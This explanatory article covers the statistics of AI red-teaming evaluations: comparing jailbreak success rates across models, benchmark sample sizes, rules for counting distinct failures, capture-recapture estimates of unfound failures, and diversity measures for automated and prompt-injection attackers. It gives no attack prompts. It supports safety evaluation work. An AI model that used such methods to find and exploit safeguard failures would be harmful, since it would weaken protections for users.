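A shared benchmark removes some of the obstacles to comparing attack success rates. Anthropic's system card reports that, across the same 1,130 attacks from a public competition, the chance of a success within 15 attempts was 2.0% for Claude Opus 5 and 20.0% for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Anthropic tested its own models without additional safeguards, while the other companies' public services may have had some, which would make the gap look smaller. But Anthropic warns that the result for Gemini 3.1 Pro is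 not directly comparable, because participants in the competition had developed some of the attacks against that model.

Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, accepts the criticism of success rates but rejects the conclusion that safety benchmarks are nearly worthless. What a benchmark can show depends on how common the failure is. If a model produces harmful output for a share *p* of prompts, the chance that *n* independent prompts reveal nothing is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Keeping this chance below 5% requires:

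| True rate of harmful output | Prompts needed |
|---|---|
| 1% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 |
| 0.01% | 29,956 |

A benchmark of 520 prompts is large enough to detect a 1% failure rate. If a model fails on none of the prompts, its failure rate is below about 0.57% with 95% confidence. Comparing two models takes far more prompts. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 1% to 0.5%, a benchmark would need about 3,700 prompts per model.

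These calculations assume independent prompts, but many benchmarks contain variations on a few templates. Kaur corrects for this by dividing the number of prompts by 1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*, where *m* is the average number of prompts per template and *ρ* is the correlation between results from the same template. With ten prompts per template and a correlation of 0.1, the 520 prompts carry about as much information as 274 independent ones. A conversation in which the attacker adapts each prompt to the last response counts as only one independent trial, however many prompts it contains.

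Kaur also shows why a high success rate doesn't make an attack a good test of safety. Suppose an attack succeeds against 90% of unsafe models and 10% of acceptably safe ones. It is then nine times as likely to fail against a safe model as against an unsafe one. If it instead succeeds against 85% of safe models, it is only 1.5 times as likely to fail against a safe one. Reporting only the 90% hides this difference. To measure both rates, researchers need some models known to be unsafe and others known to be safe, much as a contract benchmark needs both flawed and sound contracts.

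### When two prompts show the same failure

Even a valid success rate does not show how many different problems a tool has found. A scanner that repeats one effective trick 1,000 times may have a higher rate than one that finds 50 unrelated failures. When there is no list of known failures, researchers can credit each tool with the distinct failures it finds, but they first need a rule for deciding when two prompts show the same failure.

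In this invented example, two scanners' successful prompts are counted under three rules.

| What counts as one failure | Scanner A | Scanner B | Found by both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each different prompt | 300 | 500 | 2 |
| Each combination of technique and goal | 60 | 40 | 12 |
| Each type of harm | 10 | 12 | 8 |

Scanner B leads under the first and last rules, and scanner A leads under the middle one. Under the first rule, a scanner can double its count by changing a few words in every prompt. Counting types of harm has the opposite problem, because two unrelated ways to obtain malware count as one failure. A developer might prefer to count causes, so that one repair removes one failure, but it's rarely possible to tell from a response what caused it.

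*Articulation Upper Bounds for Language Models* (2026), a study of a different subject, grouped short pieces of text by how many words they shared. Under a strict rule for similarity, nearly every piece formed its own group, so the supply of distinct pieces looked endless. A scanner judged by a similar rule would appear to keep finding new failures without end.

Contract researchers can start from the line or function when they count flaws, although they still have to decide which reports describe the same flaw. A model's behaviour has no such natural unit, so researchers comparing red-teaming tools should fix their rule for counting flaws before they see the results and apply it to all the tools.

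### Estimating the failures that nobody found

Once the rule is fixed, the overlap between two tools' findings can give a rough estimate of the total. This method, called capture-recapture, comes from counting wild animals. Biologists catch and mark some fish, release them, and later check what share of a second catch is marked.

Suppose one tool finds 60 failures, another finds 40, and 12 are in both sets. The first tool found 12 of the second tool's 40, or 30%. If it finds 30% of all failures, and that 30% is 60, the total is 200:

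- estimated total = (found by first × found by second) / found by both = 60 × 40 / 12 = 200

Together the tools found 88 different failures, so the estimate implies that they missed about 112. Pooled labels alone could not show this. The estimate is imprecise because it depends on an overlap of only 12 failures. Even if all its assumptions hold, a standard approximation gives a 95% interval of roughly 120 to 265 for the total number of failures.

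The method also assumes that the second tool is no more likely to find a failure the first tool found than any other failure. In practice, some failures are easy for both tools to find. The next table shows how 440 failures could produce the same three counts.

| | Failures that exist | Found by first tool | Found by second tool | Found by both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 40 | 20 | 20 | 10 |
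| Hard | 400 | 40 | 20 | 2 |
| Total | 440 | 60 | 40 | 12 |

The tools work independently within each row, but ten of their 12 shared findings are easy. This makes the overlap look large and brings the estimate down to 200, less than half of the true total. Applying the formula to each row separately gives the correct totals of 40 and 400, but researchers would need to know which failures are easy to do that.

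Labelled contracts allow a check on capture-recapture because the true number of flaws is known. In Durieux and Abreu's set of 115 flaws, Mythril found 31, Slither found 20, and together they found 42, so both tools found the same nine. Capture-recapture would estimate a total of 31 × 20 / 9, or about 69. Much of the shortfall comes from the 32 flaws in two categories that none of the study's tools could detect. Without those, the true total is 83, still above the estimate. The overlap between two tools' findings gives no information about kinds of failure that neither tool can find.

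The estimate can also be too high. Two scanners that specialise in different failures will share few findings, however complete each is in its own area, and if they share none, the formula gives no finite answer. False alarms also raise the estimate. If 15 of the first tool's 60 findings were false alarms that the second did not repeat, removing them would lower the estimate from 200 to 150.

*Estimating the rate of defects under imperfect sampling inspection* (2017) discusses the same method for two inspectors checking for defects. The method requires the number of defects that each inspector found alone and the number that both found. Scanner studies would need to publish their findings in enough detail for others to match them across scanners, since the overlap can't be calculated from two success rates alone.

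With only one tool, researchers can instead use repeated findings to estimate the chance that the next successful attack reveals a new failure. If a scanner's 500 successful attacks reveal 88 distinct failures, and 30 of those appear only once, that chance is about 30/500, or 6%. *An Upper Bound on the Probability That a User Encounters an Undiscovered Defect* applies this idea to software. In the 2026 paper's simulations, the estimate was never below the true value on average. With a sample of 25, it averaged 29%, while the true value was 28%.

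A related formula, Chao1, estimates the total by adding *f*₁² / (2*f*₂) to the number of distinct failures found, where *f*₁ is the number that appeared once and *f*₂ the number that appeared twice. If 30 of the 88 failures appeared once and 15 appeared twice, the estimate is 88 + 30² / 30, or 118. Both calculations include only failures that this scanner could find by continuing in the same way. A scanner that keeps using one type of attack will soon stop finding anything new, even if the model has many other failures.

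### Measuring the coverage of automated attacks

Some recent studies of automated red-teaming report coverage or diversity as well as attack success. *Learning-Based Automated Adversarial Red-Teaming for Robustness Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2025) treats red-teaming as a search for failures in distinct categories, with evidence that people can check. It compares methods using the same number of queries for each, which matters because a tool that sends more prompts has more chances to find new failures.

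*Exposing Long-Tail Safety Failures in Large Language Models* (2026) tests PDPS, a method that looks for varied responses to a prompt instead of drawing many independent ones. The researchers first checked whether PDPS reached at least 80% of the success rate from 1,024 independent responses. They then counted the unsafe responses each method found, since two methods can succeed on the same prompts but find different numbers of unsafe responses. On Llama models, PDPS consistently found more unsafe responses than the alternatives. On Alibaba's Qwen models, the results were mixed compared with diverse beam search, an older method for producing varied text.

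Finally, the researchers measured how much the unsafe responses differed from one another, using only prompts with at least two. They used five measures:

- Distinct-n, the share of word sequences that are not repeats;
- Self-BLEU, which measures how far each response's wording overlaps with the others;
- unigram entropy, which measures how evenly the responses use different words;
- cosine distance between numerical representations of the responses;
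- BERTScore diversity, which uses a language model to compare meaning.

Using several measures makes it harder for a method to score well just by swapping synonyms. But all five measures compare texts, and the same failure can produce two very different texts. The average distance can also fall when a tool finds more failures. Suppose one tool finds two failures that are 0.8 apart. A second tool finds those two and two more, with every other pair 0.4 apart. The second tool's average distance is (0.8 + 5 × 0.4) / 6, or 0.47, compared with 0.8 for the first. A count of distinct failures would correctly rank the second tool higher, provided that the matching rule was sound.

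Attackers trained by reinforcement learning are especially likely to lack diversity, because the training rewards whatever worked before. *Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming* (2026) recommends tracking the distribution of attacks alongside their success rate. A rising rate could mean that the attacker is repeating one reliable attack.

This can also affect a model's defences, because developers train models on the attacks that red-teamers find. *AutoPI* (2026), a study of prompt injection, cites a case in which researchers expanded a model's training with attacks based on just two templates. The success rate of an unfamiliar family of attacks then rose from 25.7% to 30.7%. *AutoPI* recommends reporting coverage next to the success rate, but notes that each study it reviews measures diversity over its own set of strategies. A tool that covers 8 of 10 strategies on one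 list may therefore have a narrower range than one that covers 20 of 50 on another.
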